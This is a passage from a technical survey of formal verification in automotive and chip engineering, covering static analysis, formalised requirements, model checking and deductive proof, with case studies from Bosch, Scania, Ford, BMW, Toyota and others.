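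PSA compared the two main analysers, Polyspace and Astrée, in *Formal verification of automotive embedded software* (Todorov, Boulanger and Taha, 2018). On 300,000 lines of C, the tools raised few enough alarms for engineers to reasonably work through. Both tools are sound, but their alarm counts differed. Sound tools can raise different false alarms and use different definitions of an error. One of the slides shows a program that inverts all the bits of 1 and stores the result in 8 bits. C calculates −2 and stores it as 254, which is legal and may be intended but could also be a mistake.

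In his thesis, Todorov found Polyspace easier to use than Astrée but much slower. Astrée offered more control, and an experienced user could tune it until no false alarms remained. He also tried Astrée on a module that keeps a car's lights on if something fails. The module had passed all its tests. Its code had been generated from a model, and some PSA engineers thought such code needed no analysis. Astrée reported one uninitialised variable and two overflows. The uninitialised variable was a false alarm, because the model guaranteed a starting value that was not visible in the code. The overflows were real and could have trapped the program in an endless loop.

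PSA's comparison was a research project, but Bosch has kept using the technique. According to AbsInt's *Static Analysis at Bosch*, the steering division switched to Astrée because it was faster and more accurate than the previous tools and its results took less time to review. According to a separate AbsInt account, the division switched in spring 2018, and its developers can start an analysis by typing "make astree". *Establishing Sound Static Analysis for Integration Verification of Large-Scale Software* (Schmidt, 2019) applies the same approach to programs of several million lines. By 2023 developers were using the module-level framework in their daily work.

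These accounts come from Bosch's own staff and its supplier, but they cover several kinds of product over five years. Sound analysis is a regular step in parts of Bosch. For other car companies, the evidence here consists of trials and vendors' statements, so "niche use" is the safer description of the industry as a whole. Rule checking is more widespread, and Kästner and colleagues describe MISRA C as the typical basis for safety-critical car software.

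### Whether it spread because it needs no specification

These tools may have succeeded partly because users do not have to write a specification. The rule that a program must never divide by zero applies to all programs, so the vendor can build it into the tool. Todorov contrasts this with model checking and deductive proof, which require engineers to identify the properties first. Huisman and colleagues cite an estimate that writing such formal requirements may take 30% of a project's time before anyone writes code.

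The analyser still needs a description of the possible inputs. Car companies often have this information already, because many use AUTOSAR, a standard software architecture whose interfaces engineers describe in machine-readable files. If such a file limits a signal to between 0 and 32,000, Bosch's framework turns the limit into a contract. MathWorks' *Verifying AUTOSAR Software Components with Polyspace Code Prover* describes similar support in Polyspace since 2018. In Bosch's three case studies, the framework inferred 302 contracts and experts wrote 19. Thirteen of the handwritten contracts were for the cruise control, where they cut the number of alarms from 301 to 173.

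Static analysis was easy to try because the properties it checks were built in and developers did not have to write a specification. That does not explain the timing of its adoption, since the properties were built in from the start and developers still complained for years about slow analyses and false alarms. Bosch's steering division gave speed, accuracy and review time as reasons for changing tools. Improvements in these areas made the technique practical to keep using.

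It also limits what the tools can prove. The steering lock could engage on a country road without any run-time error. To rule that out, somebody has to write down when the lock may engage.

### What Rust rules out

Programming languages can prevent some of these errors before any separate analysis. Rust gives each piece of data a single owner and allows either several readers or one writer at a time. The compiler rejects code that breaks these rules, which prevents data races and pointers to memory that the program has already released. It also rejects reads of uninitialised variables. Programmers can bypass some of this protection in sections marked "unsafe", which they often need for direct access to hardware.

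Rust still allows other run-time errors. A check normally stops the program at an out-of-bounds array access or a division by zero. This protects the memory, but a brake controller that stops can also be dangerous. Depending on the settings, an integer overflow either stops the program or silently produces a wrong number. In the truck brake controller, 609 of Astrée's 797 individual alarms concerned overflows and invalid ranges, most of which Rust's compiler would not have resolved. Rust also doesn't limit stack use or execution time.

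Carmakers have only begun to use Rust. Volvo Cars ships Rust in the EX90, on a low-power processor that wakes other parts of the car's central computer. In 2023 the German company Ferrous Systems had its Rust compiler, Ferrocene, qualified for work up to ASIL D, which removed one obstacle to wider use. Carmakers still have many millions of lines of C and will need analysers for that code for a long time.

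## Writing requirements that a tool can check

A vendor can build a check for division by zero into a tool, but not the requirements for a particular product. Somebody has to formalise those requirements by restating the engineers' ordinary sentences in a language with an exact meaning.

### From a sentence to a formula

*Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Post and Hoenicke, 2012) describes how the car supplier Bosch, where Post worked, writes requirements that a tool can check. In the paper's example, if a diagnostic request named IRTest is active, the infrared lamps must come on within 10 seconds.

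The engineer first picks a sentence pattern, a fixed English sentence with blanks. The one that fits here is "if P holds, then S holds after at most c time unit(s)". The engineer replaces P with IRTest, S with IRLampsOn and c with 10 seconds. The result still reads as English, so colleagues and suppliers can check it without learning logic.

A program then translates the sentence into temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. In metric temporal logic, a common version, the requirement becomes:

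□ (IRTest → ◇≤10 IRLampsOn)

The square means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some moment within the next 10 seconds". Post and Hoenicke's tool uses a related logic, but the engineers never have to read it. The formula specifies several things that the original sentence did not.

| Open question | Answer under the formula |
|---|---|
| Does the limit run from the start or the end of the request? | It runs from every moment of the request, so the start sets the first deadline |
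| Does a request that ends after two seconds still count? | Yes |
| Do the lamps have to switch on, or may they already be on? | They may already be on |
| How long must they stay on? | There is no minimum, so a brief flash can satisfy a short request |

An engineer who wants the lamps to stay on throughout the test has to add another requirement.

The right pattern is sometimes unclear. Another Bosch requirement is that an assistance function switches off when the system is in error mode. If one part of the software sets the error mode and another part reads it slightly later, the function cannot switch off at the same instant, and the engineer has to allow a delay of perhaps 10 milliseconds.

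Engineers also leave out facts that they take for granted. In *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, Post, Menzel and Podelski had a Bosch engineer and an outsider separately rewrite the same 30 requirements. The two mostly chose the same patterns. One requirement, though, was that the software use a voltage value from the car's network when the local measurement was unavailable. The outsider translated this literally, while the engineer added that the network must be running.

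### Checking requirements against each other

Once the requirements are formulas, a tool can look for contradictions before any software exists. The simplest is inconsistency, where no system could satisfy all the requirements, for example if the lamps must always be on and never on. Another is vacuity, where a requirement can never take effect. If a second requirement forbids IRTest from ever being active, the ten-second limit never applies, and one of the two requirements is probably a mistake.

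Timing conflicts are harder to see. Suppose a second requirement keeps the lamps off for at least 6 seconds whenever IRTest is active. If a request lasts from second 4 to second 10, the lamps must come on by second 14 but stay off until second 16. A request that lasts only from second 4 to second 5 causes no conflict, since the lamps can come on between seconds 11 and 14. A reviewer who considers only a short request will find nothing wrong.

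Limiting each request to 3 seconds would not solve the problem. Two one-second requests, starting at seconds 4 and 9, would together keep the lamps off until second 16, past the same deadline.

The tool finds such conflicts by turning each requirement into a small state machine with a clock. It runs all the machines together and searches for a reachable situation in which no next step satisfies every requirement. This search suffers from state explosion, and Post and Hoenicke's tool ran out of memory on some sets. *Scalable Analysis of Real-Time Requirements* (Langenfeld, Dietsch and colleagues, 2019) presents a successor that can check each pair of timed requirements together with all the untimed ones. It handles much larger sets and identifies the requirements in conflict, but in this mode it misses conflicts that arise only among three or more timed requirements.

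### What the Bosch studies found

Post and colleagues tested the existing patterns on 289 requirements from five Bosch projects, in areas such as engine control and driver assistance. After they removed headings, duplicates and statements that did not describe behaviour, 245 remained. The patterns could not express 39 of these. In 25 of the 39, something had to be possible, such as starting the engine when the gear is in park, and three new patterns covered all 25.

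Of the last 14 requirements, five described the product's appearance and one concerned other control units. The other eight were too unclear for the engineer or the researchers to understand. One of these eight called for a warning in the "central line of vision" without defining that phrase.

Post and Hoenicke then checked 16 sets of requirements that Bosch's engineers had already reviewed. Each set covered one component and had 9 to 81 requirements.

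| Check | Sets with an error | Sets without | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Vacuity | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Timing conflict | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The vacuous requirement was that energy recovery should start when the accelerator position was 0 and the driver was braking. Another requirement limited the accelerator position to "between 0 and 100", which someone had formalised as excluding 0, so energy recovery could never start. The engineers fixed this by stating that the range includes its endpoints.

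The timing conflicts took more work. Removing one could take up to ten rounds of changes, because the next check kept finding another conflict. In one set of ten requirements, the team deleted two, changed five and added seven.

Formalising a requirement took two to three minutes on average, most of it spent working out what the original meant. An engineer new to the patterns needed up to ten minutes for each of the first few requirements. The longest check ran for about an hour and a half. Engineers found the patterns easy to read but struggled with the tool's counterexamples, a problem that Bosch later studied.

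By 2019, Langenfeld and colleagues had applied the successor tool to ten Bosch device specifications with 26 to 701 requirements each. It reported about 310 problems, and Bosch classified 100 of them as major, although people had reviewed the requirements several times. Bosch had not yet classified the other results, and newer requirements had already replaced the ones that produced them. The total is a poor measure of the number of separate mistakes, since one error can cause many conflicts. One device had 109 timing conflicts among 100 requirements, while the largest specification had none.

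The people who built these tools also evaluated them, and people outside the companies did much of the formalisation. *Formal Requirements in an Informal World* (Dietsch, Langenfeld and Westphal) describes projects for car and railway companies in which students did most of the formalisation, supervised by university researchers. The companies liked not having to train their own staff. *Hanfor* (Becker, Dietsch and colleagues, 2021) presents the open-source tool that supports this process. The tool catches simple mistakes during formalisation and, when the client sends a new version, marks the changed requirements for review.

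Bosch and the University of Freiburg worked on the method for most of a decade and used it on real products. But none of these accounts shows Bosch's own engineers running the checks routinely, so the method falls between "pilot only" and "niche use".

### Two trials at Scania

Scania tried using formal requirements to generate tests. In learning-based testing, the tool starts without a model of the software. It sends inputs, observes the outputs and builds a provisional model from them. A model checker then searches this model for a run that breaks a requirement, and the tool tries that run on the real software. If the software behaves as predicted, the tool has found a violation. Otherwise the model was wrong, and the tool corrects it and continues.

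Nyberg and colleagues tested this on a truck's dual-circuit steering, which had 32 informal requirements. They could formalise 21 after extensive rewriting. Some of the other 11 did not relate inputs to outputs, and some referred to a particular test rig. The researchers then planted ten faults in the software. The tool missed two of them, and Scania's existing tests missed three. A difference of one fault in ten is too small to show that either method is better. The tool missed changes to boundary values, while the existing tests missed changes to outputs, so using both might catch more.

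One run took about seven hours, which made larger experiments impractical. *Virtualised Embedded Systems for Testing and Development (VIRTUES)* (Meinke and Rasmusson, 2017) reports on the wider project, in which Scania and the university KTH connected the tool to a simulated ECU. The paper estimates that 90% of the work on Scania's physical test rigs could move to such a simulation if somebody turned it into a product. The project's version was still a research platform, and learning-based testing at Scania remained a pilot.

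The other trial covered how engineers break down a safety goal into requirements for individual components. At each level, the lower requirements together should guarantee the higher one. Scania's in-house research tool checked this with Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a set of logical statements true. The tool can use Z3 to search for a case in which all the lower requirements hold and the higher one fails. If no such case exists, the breakdown is correct.

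For example, suppose backup steering must start whenever the main circuit fails. One lower-level requirement makes the software request the backup pump when a sensor reports low flow, and another makes the pump start on request. Z3 would find the case where the circuit has failed but the sensor does not report low flow. The engineers would then know they also need a requirement for the sensor.

Scania's team found this kind of formalisation "truly difficult". High-level requirements that seemed easy to state contained many ambiguities. Immediate feedback helped most, because engineers could usually see which of their changes had caused a problem. The team concluded that faster answers could be worth some loss of accuracy. Some of Bosch's checks took hours, which is too slow to help an engineer while writing a requirement.

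### Searching for a simulation that fails

Many car requirements concern quantities such as pressure or speed, which change continuously. Signal temporal logic extends metric temporal logic to these quantities. It also lets a tool calculate a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a simulation satisfies a requirement. A negative score means the simulation violates the requirement.

Suppose that brake pressure must reach at least 50 bar within 0.3 seconds and must not exceed 80 bar during the first 0.5 seconds:

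◇≤0.3 (p ≥ 50) and □≤0.5 (p ≤ 80)

A simulation gives these values:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure p (bar) | 0 | 22 | 41 | 56 | 71 | 68 |
| p − 50 | −50 | −28 | −9 | 6 | – | – |
| 80 − p | 80 | 58 | 39 | 24 | 9 | 12 |

The first part has to hold at only one moment, so its score is the largest margin in its row, 6 bar. The second part has to hold at every moment, so its score is the smallest margin in its row, 9 bar. Both parts must hold, so the overall score is the smaller of the two, 6 bar.

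A falsification tool uses the score to search for a violation. It changes an input, such as the supply voltage or the way the driver presses the pedal, and runs the simulation again. If a lower voltage reduces the score from 6 to 3, the tool tries even lower voltages. If the score falls below zero, say to −2, the tool has found a counterexample. A pass or fail result would not show which changes bring the system closer to a violation.

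Falsification needs only a simulator, so it works on detailed Simulink models with floating-point numbers and physical equations that many exhaustive tools cannot handle. But finding no violation does not prove that none exists, because the search can get stuck at an input where every small change raises the score and miss a failure elsewhere.

In 2013, a Toyota researcher and colleagues at the University of California used falsification to work out requirements that nobody had written down. An engineer supplied a template, such as a limit on overshoot with the number left blank. The tool filled in the tightest value that fitted the simulations so far, searched for a simulation that broke it, and repeated these steps. The method exposed a bug in a prototype controller for a diesel engine. In 2014, Toyota researchers published engine-control models with formal requirements, which tool developers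 have since used to compare their tools. This work involved prototypes and benchmarks, so it counts as a pilot and does not show routine use in Toyota's production software.

### The value of formalising without a proof

Nyberg and colleagues argue that working more formally could benefit even a company that never uses formal methods, because it forces engineers to be more rigorous. Dietsch and colleagues report that their clients valued the process as an external review, even when the analysis found no errors.

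The Bosch results support part of this claim. Trying to fit requirements to patterns exposed eight that nobody could understand. But only the automatic check found the timing conflicts in seven of the 16 sets, which both the original reviews and the careful rewriting had missed. Companies that formalise their requirements without checking them automatically would probably find vague wording but miss many conflicts.

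The savings also depend on which defects a project has. In *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, Langenfeld, Post and Podelski classified 588 defects that Bosch recorded over four and a half years while developing a voltage converter for hybrid cars. Only 31 were inconsistencies. Reviews caught 22 of these, and the other nine took an average of 29 hours each to fix, or about 260 hours in total. Formalising all of the project's roughly 2,000 system requirements, at two to three minutes each, would have taken 67 to 100 hours.

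That comparison favours formalising, but it leaves out the time needed to interpret results and keep the formulas up to date. The check might also have missed some of the nine inconsistencies. The one that took longest to fix, at 86 hours, involved 16 requirements from different documents. The project's engineers already wrote their functional requirements with the patterns in mind, which may have kept the number of inconsistencies low.

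Incorrect or incomplete requirements were far more common, at 61% of all defects. In one requirement, the engineers had written an overshoot allowance as the limit when they meant the target voltage plus that allowance. A consistency check finds such a mistake only if the faulty requirement contradicts another one, so somebody who knows what the converter should do still has to read the requirements.

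Even that person may look for the answer in the wrong place. When Scania's requirements were ambiguous, the researchers often consulted the existing code to interpret them. They acknowledged the risk that they had then checked the code against its own behavior rather than its designers' intent.

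## Model checking of control software and chips

Once someone has stated a requirement exactly, a model checker can search the system's reachable states for violations. Some model checkers need a separate model of the system, while others work directly on C code.

### Reachable states, bounds and induction

Suppose a program keeps a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 at every step and returns to 0 after 5. The counter occupies three bits, so it could hold any number from 0 to 7. The program uses it to pick an entry from a table that ends at entry 6, so the counter must never be 7.

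The simplest check follows the program from its starting state and records each state the program reaches: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then 0 again. After that the states repeat, so these six are the only reachable ones. None of them is 7, so the requirement always holds. A real controller with hundreds of variables would have far too many states to list.

Bounded model checking looks only at runs of up to k steps. The tool combines the starting condition I, the rule for taking a step T and the requirement P into one formula, and a solver looks for values that make it true. For k = 2 the formula is:

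I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ ¬P(s₁) ∨ ¬P(s₂))

It describes a run that begins correctly, takes two steps and breaks the requirement at some point. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the program is correct for its first two steps, but the third could still go wrong. For example, if the programmer forgot to return the counter to 0, it would reach 7 at step 7, and a check of six steps would miss the error. Many car controllers take a step every 10 milliseconds, so a check of 100 steps covers only the first second of operation.

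A method called k-induction can extend a bounded check to runs of any length. It first checks the first k states of every run. Then it asks whether k good states in a row, starting anywhere, can lead to a bad one. For k = 2:

T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ P(s₀) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ ¬P(s₂)

This formula omits the starting condition, so it applies to any point in a run. If it has no solution, the requirement cannot fail for the first time at any point.

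With k = 1, the method fails on the counter because state 6 satisfies the requirement and leads to 7. The program never reaches 6, but the formula doesn't exclude it. With k = 2, some other state would have to come before 6, and none does, because 5 leads back to 0. The solver therefore finds no solution, which completes the proof.

If an input could pause the counter, no value of k would be large enough, because the formula would allow the counter to stay at 6 for any number of steps and then move to 7. A person or another tool would have to supply the fact that the counter never exceeds 5. When such a fact is missing in real code, the tool may give only a bounded result.

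### Two prototype controllers at Ford

Ford and RWTH Aachen University spent two years studying whether model checking could work on code for mass production. They used two prototypes that save fuel by disconnecting the engine from the wheels while the car coasts. Driveline State Request determines when to disconnect and reconnect, and E-Clutch Control calculates the clutch torque. Neither is safety-critical. The researchers generated C code from the Simulink models and checked it with a commercial tool from BTC Embedded Systems.

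Ford supplied 112 requirements as Word documents, and 35 of them were ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. Analysing and formalising the requirements took more than 70% of the project's time, although the people doing it already knew model checking.

In 2018 the team reported 20 mismatches between the code and the requirements. Some were small slips, such as "<" where the requirement specified "≤". Others used the wrong version of a signal, for example the one before a processing step instead of the one after it. In one case, somebody had corrected a logical error in the model but left it in the requirements. All 20 mismatches were already in the Simulink models, so the code generator had not caused any of them, and checking the models could in principle have found them.

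For 29 requirements, the tool gave only a bounded result, and the number of steps it checked depended heavily on whether the calibration parameters were fixed. In one case it reached 151 steps (1.5 seconds of driving) with fixed parameters, but only 8 (0.08 seconds) when they could vary. Five clutch controller requirements that were proved with fixed parameters were violated when the parameters could vary. The researchers also made the task easier by shortening the time limits in the requirements to 50 milliseconds, when typical limits run up to 5 seconds.

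Cutting the program down helped the team get full proofs. They took ten requirements that concerned one part of the driveline controller and extracted about 350 lines of code for that part. The tool fully proved all ten on the extracted code, though it had fully proved none of them on the entire controller.

### How open-source tools compared

BTC's tool is expensive to replace once a company depends on it, so it matters whether free tools could do the same work. In *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020) ran eleven open-source model checkers on the two Ford controllers. All eleven had competed in SV-COMP, the main annual competition for such tools. The researchers split the requirements into 179 properties and allowed two hours of processor time for each.

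| Tool | Properties proved or refuted |
|---|---|
| BTC EmbeddedValidator (commercial) | 80% |
| CBMC with the researchers' k-induction extension | 63% |
| CBMC | About 20% |
| UltimateTaipan | About 20% |
| ESBMC | 10% |
| Eight other open-source tools | 5% at most |

BTC's figure consists of 100 proofs and 43 violations, and most of its remaining results were bounded. BTC ran on a weaker computer than the others.

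CBMC is a bounded model checker for C, so by itself it found violations but could not prove much. The researchers added k-induction with a short program, which they call almost trivial, that rewrites the code before CBMC checks it. The program works only on code with one endless main loop, which is how generated controllers are built. BTC's tool also contains a version of CBMC, so much of the gap between 20% and 80% seems to come from fitting the tool to the code. Westhofen and colleagues say that using the code's structure is the key to better coverage.

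Most failures occurred because a tool ran out of time or memory. Floating-point numbers, pointers and operations on individual bits contributed to this because the solver may have to represent each variable bit by bit. One tool also replaced some floating-point expressions with zero and then stopped without a result. In two cases, BTC reported that a property held for ten steps, but CBMC found a violation after two. Both properties tested whether two floating-point numbers were equal, and the result of such a test can depend on whether the processor keeps 64 or 80 bits for intermediate results.

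Software bugs were also common. ESBMC failed on 97% of the driveline properties because it passed faulty input to its solver, and 2LS crashed on every property. UltimateTaipan reported violations of 16 properties that BTC had proved. The code was too complex for the researchers to settle these disagreements by hand, so they took BTC's answers as the reference. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often BTC is wrong.

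These were the March 2019 versions of the tools, and their developers fixed some of the bugs quickly. However, they could not test against Ford's code because it is confidential. The published work amounts to a pilot for Ford.

### Models that engineers build by hand

Scania compared two model checkers on the software that estimates how much fuel is in a truck's tank. Nyberg and colleagues chose seven requirements, five of which depended on time. Simulink Design Verifier, a MathWorks add-on for Simulink, took 1 to 238 seconds per requirement and about nine minutes in total. Engineers found it easy to use because they could write requirements as Simulink blocks. But the component was simple, and two of the proofs took about four minutes each, so the team doubted that the tool could handle larger components.

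The other tool, Uppaal, checks timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. It checked one of the requirements in 0.2 seconds, but the engineers first had to build the model by hand, which took much longer than they expected. Uppaal does not support fractional numbers, so they had to scale everything to whole numbers. If 25 stands for 0.25, for instance, then 25 × 25 = 625 stands for 0.0625, and the engineer has to track the change in scale from hundredths to ten-thousandths. The project ended before the team had checked all seven requirements with Uppaal. Someone would also have had to confirm that the hand-built model matched the original.

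The trial did not go beyond the pilot stage. Ford had a similar experience when it tried Simulink Design Verifier on a prototype parking assistant, and reported that the tool fell short of what industrial development needed.

A hand-built model can make more sense before the design is implemented. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes one for a BMW control system intended for cars that allow the driver to look away from the road. The system has a main and a backup part. If something fails, its arbitration logic must switch to one of three fallback modes, and BMW wanted to show that it would choose the right one after any single or double failure. Testing every combination of failures at every possible moment was not feasible.

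The model had about 1,500 lines, 69 state variables and 38 requirements in temporal logic. The team used the model checker NuSMV, with bounded checking to avoid state explosion. They split the work by combination of failures and ran the pieces in parallel. The bound is less of a problem here than in the example of the counter, because the requirement concerns a short period after a failure. Still, a failure late in a journey might occur in a state that no bounded run had reached.

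BMW also had an unusually good starting point because its safety documents already contained a table showing the required mode for each pair of failures. The team did not have to work out from prose what the system should do.

### AUTOSAR components at TTTech Auto

In *Model Checking AUTOSAR Components with CBMC* (2021), Durand, Fazekas and colleagues automated much of the preparation at TTTech Auto, a supplier in Vienna. Their scripts read AUTOSAR's interface descriptions and produced a stand-in for the rest of the car, which can send the component being checked any value in each input's stated range. The proof therefore covers whatever the other components might send, and it still holds when they change as long as the ranges stay the same.

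| Component | Lines of C | Assertions | Bounded check (5 rounds) | k-induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle client | 1,469 | 370 | No violation, 103 s | Proved, 45 s |
| Life-cycle server | 4,923 | 1,824 | No violation, 135 s | Proved, 91 s |
| Vehicle communication | 15,973 | 15,597 | No violation, 158 s | Proved, 292 s |
| Middleware | 16,536 | 9,780 | No result in an hour | No result in an hour |

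The assertion counts are for the k-induction runs, which included a few more properties than the bounded runs. The life-cycle components control when each of the platform's computers starts up and shuts down.

In all three successful cases, k = 1 was enough. The researchers credit the static analyser Frama-C, which they ran first to calculate the possible values of each global variable. These ranges do the same job as the fact that the counter never exceeds 5. Without them, CBMC reported impossible array errors in the life-cycle server. The researchers checked the ranges separately before relying on them.

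Verification of the middleware failed because the code handles message buffers and areas of shared memory, which turn into very large formulas. Length was not the cause, since the middleware was barely longer than the communication component. When the team simplified the buffers and shared memory, CBMC produced so many false alarms that the results were useless.

CBMC found no real bugs. It reported an overflow, but only because an interface description allowed a wider range of values than the software actually used. CBMC automatically generated most of the assertions, which checked for faults such as overflow and invalid pointers. A sound static analyser can check for many of the same faults. Only a few assertions described how these particular components should behave, and writing them required close knowledge of the code. The work grew out of a master's thesis and counts as a pilot.

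### Driving decisions

Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, applied model checking to the behaviour planner of their highway driving system while the product was in development. The planner decides when to accelerate, brake or change lanes. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues describe tools that automatically translate the planner's C++ code into a model. The researchers combined this model with one of a three-lane motorway on which other cars may brake hard or change lanes at almost any time.

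The model checker found two ways in which the planner could cause a crash. In one, the planner tracked only the nearest car in front. When that car began to move out of the lane, the planner accelerated, although a second car further ahead was braking hard. In the other, the automated car and another car merged into the middle lane from opposite sides. The researchers confirmed each crash by replaying it in a simulator with the full driving software. They acknowledge that ordinary testing could have found both problems, though with much more effort.

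The team considered two minutes acceptable for a check after each code change, four hours for a nightly run, and five days or more for a check before a release.

| Other cars in the model | Average time, bounded | Average time, unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | About 1 minute or less | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | About 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | About 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days |
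| 10 | 19.6 minutes | Not reported |

These averages make the unbounded method look faster than it was, because they exclude runs that the team stopped, some after weeks. The planner contained an error in all the timed runs, so the tool searched for a crash and never had to prove that none was possible. The model also assumed perfect sensors and advanced in one-second steps. The researchers leave open what a proof on this model would show about a real car.

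The checks were repeated on successive versions of one product, so they are closer to niche use than the trials at Ford and Scania were. But Bosch presents the deployment as an example, and there is no sign yet that the checks became a routine step.

Nenchev's group works on smaller controllers and aims for full proofs. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and Gerasimou, 2025) presents CoCoSaFe, a framework that checks a controller's code before the car runs it. In a 2024 case study, the group tested a related approach on four kinds of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

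The method first calculates a safe set of speeds and distances, from which the car can always stay safe if it reacts correctly. Suppose a car must keep at least one second behind the next one. It is travelling at 30 metres per second, 31 metres behind a car doing 20, so the gap is just over a second. If the car brakes at the assumed maximum of 4 m/s², then 0.2 seconds later it is doing 29.2 metres per second at a distance of about 29.1 metres, and the gap is just under a second. The original position is therefore outside the safe set, even though it satisfied the one-second rule.

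CBMC then checks whether a single step of the actual code keeps the car in the safe set from any starting point in that set. If it does, the result extends by induction to a journey of any length, so the tool never has to analyze a long run.

Only the model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, passed every check. Its code ran to more than 5,500 lines. The other three controllers sometimes braked too gently when the car in front braked as hard as it could. One of those three was a small neural network with 30 neurons in its hidden layer. CBMC ran out of time on it, so the group had to use a specialised verifier for the network itself. Most checks took minutes on an ordinary workstation.

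The controllers were typical designs that the group used in simulation, and no company had sold them in a car. The proofs also assume perfect sensors and brakes that respond exactly as commanded. The work is a pilot, but it suggests a way to avoid choosing between a bounded result and a search that may never end.

### Test cases from the same engines

A model checker can produce tests as well as proofs. Suppose a line of code runs only after the driver has kept the accelerator released for 50 steps in a row. A random test that releases the pedal at each step with probability one half has about one chance in a million billion of reaching that line in 50 steps. A test-generation tool instead gives the model checker the requirement that the line never runs. If the model checker finds a counterexample, that sequence of inputs reaches the line and can be used as the test. If it proves the requirement,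 the line is dead code that the engineers can remove.

*Model-checking and Model-based Testing of Automotive Embedded Systems*, a 2014 thesis by Raluca Marinescu, applies this to a prototype in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the pedal and the brakes. A version of Uppaal generates runs of the model, and another program turns them into Python scripts that test the real software.

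This use avoids several of the obstacles to proof. Engineers need such tests anyway to follow ISO 26262's recommendations on coverage. As with other counterexamples, they can check each test by replaying it, which reduces the need for tool qualification. If the tool reaches 90% of the targets, engineers can write the remaining tests by hand, whereas a 90% finished proof is of little use. A bounded search is enough because a test is always finite.

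Researchers have moved in the same direction. According to *DFG COOP*, a project page of the university group SoSy-Lab, Dirk Beyer and Thomas Lemberger found in a 2025 comparison that almost all the test generators in the competition Test-Comp include formal methods, and that these generators now find more bugs than the model checkers they were compared with.

The tool generates the test inputs, but somebody still has to specify the correct outputs. Companies often take these from the Simulink model and check that the code produces the same ones. This comparison misses any error that the code reproduces from the model. In the Ford study, all 20 errors were in the models, so the code would have matched the models and the tests would have passed.

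BTC and MathWorks both sell test generation alongside proof. This shows they expect customers for it, but not how many engineers use it.

### Why chips are different

Model checking has been far more successful in chip design, where its use counts as routine in the terms applied to cars. Fritzsch and colleagues quote a statement that all major microprocessor manufacturers use it to verify their designs. By 2009 Intel had replaced most simulation-based testing with formal verification for the part of its Core i7 processor that carries out calculations.

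Engineers describe a digital chip in a hardware description language, as registers that store bits and logic that calculates their next values at each clock tick. They write short properties next to the design, for example that a shared connection never serves two units at once. A model checker then tries to prove these properties. A related technique, equivalence checking, proves that a circuit behaves the same after software has optimised it. The earlier version of the circuit serves as the specification, so engineers don't have to write a separate one.

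Formal proof can also help engineers estimate the effects of random hardware faults in car chips, such as a wire stuck at 0. ISO 26262 requires these estimates. At ASIL D, the target is that no more than 1% of the relevant failure rate comes from faults that could directly violate a safety goal and that no safety mechanism covers.

Suppose a block has a total failure rate of 100 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Fault simulation shows that safety mechanisms catch 97.5 FIT. The effects of the other 2.5 FIT are unknown, so engineers have to treat them as dangerous, and only 97.5% of the failure rate counts as caught or safe. A formal tool can compare the circuit with and without a fault and search for any input that makes a safety-relevant output differ. If it proves that no such input exists for faults worth 1.6 FIT, only 0.9 FIT remain, and the figure rises to 99.1%. Simulation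 alone could not prove this, because an untried input might still make an output differ.

For chips, a proof improves a number that the assessor will look at. Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys all sell formal fault analysis for this purpose, but that doesn't show how many car-chip makers use it. ISO 26262 has no comparable incentive for proofs about software.

Some of hardware's advantages are technical. A chip has a fixed number of registers and a clear definition of a step, and it cannot create new data structures while it runs. But the generated controllers at Ford share most of these features, and most of the open-source tools still failed on them. Whole chips are also much too large to prove at once, so engineers work block by block, accept many bounded results, and still simulate a great deal.

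How chip teams work probably matters as much. They usually employ specialist verification engineers, whereas Scania has all-round developers. Many properties concern standard connections between blocks, so a vendor can write them once and sell them to many customers. Engineers can also check the same properties in ordinary simulation, which catches errors even if the proof never finishes.

The largest difference is the cost of a late mistake. In 1994 a fault in the Pentium processor's division unit led Intel to offer replacements, at a cost of $475 million. Even before a chip goes on sale, correcting an error can take months and require new production masks, which cost millions of dollars for an advanced design. A carmaker that can update its software wirelessly has less reason to pay for a proof before release, at least for faults that would annoy drivers but not endanger them.

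## Proving code against contracts

A model checker searches a program's states automatically, so it can run out of time or memory on a large program. Deductive verification avoids this by checking one function at a time against a contract, but engineers have to write the contracts. A tool then uses logic to prove that each function's code satisfies its contract.

### From a contract to a proof

A function's precondition is what it may assume when called, and its postcondition is what it must guarantee when it returns. The contract usually also lists the variables that the function may change. At each call, the tool proves that the precondition holds and then relies on the postcondition, so it doesn't have to analyse the called function again.

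AdaCore's *Zenseact Chooses SPARK for Automotive Safety*, another of the vendor's case studies, includes a short procedure that determines whether the driver is pressing the accelerator pedal. It reports a press only after several positive samples in a row, so a single false reading has no effect. With a limit of three samples, the procedure works like this:

- If the sample is positive and the counter is below 3, add 1 to the counter.
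- If the sample is positive and the counter is already 3, leave it there.
- If the sample is negative, set the counter to 0.
- Report the pedal as pressed exactly when the counter is 3.

The case study prints this code without a contract. A useful contract has to refer to earlier samples, which a single call cannot see. Engineers can solve this with a ghost variable, which exists only for the proof and has no effect on the running program. Here the ghost variable "run" is the true number of positive samples since the last negative one, with no upper limit. If "count" is the program's own counter, the contract could be:

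- Precondition: count = min(run, 3)
- Postcondition: count = min(run, 3), and the pedal is reported as pressed exactly when run ≥ 3

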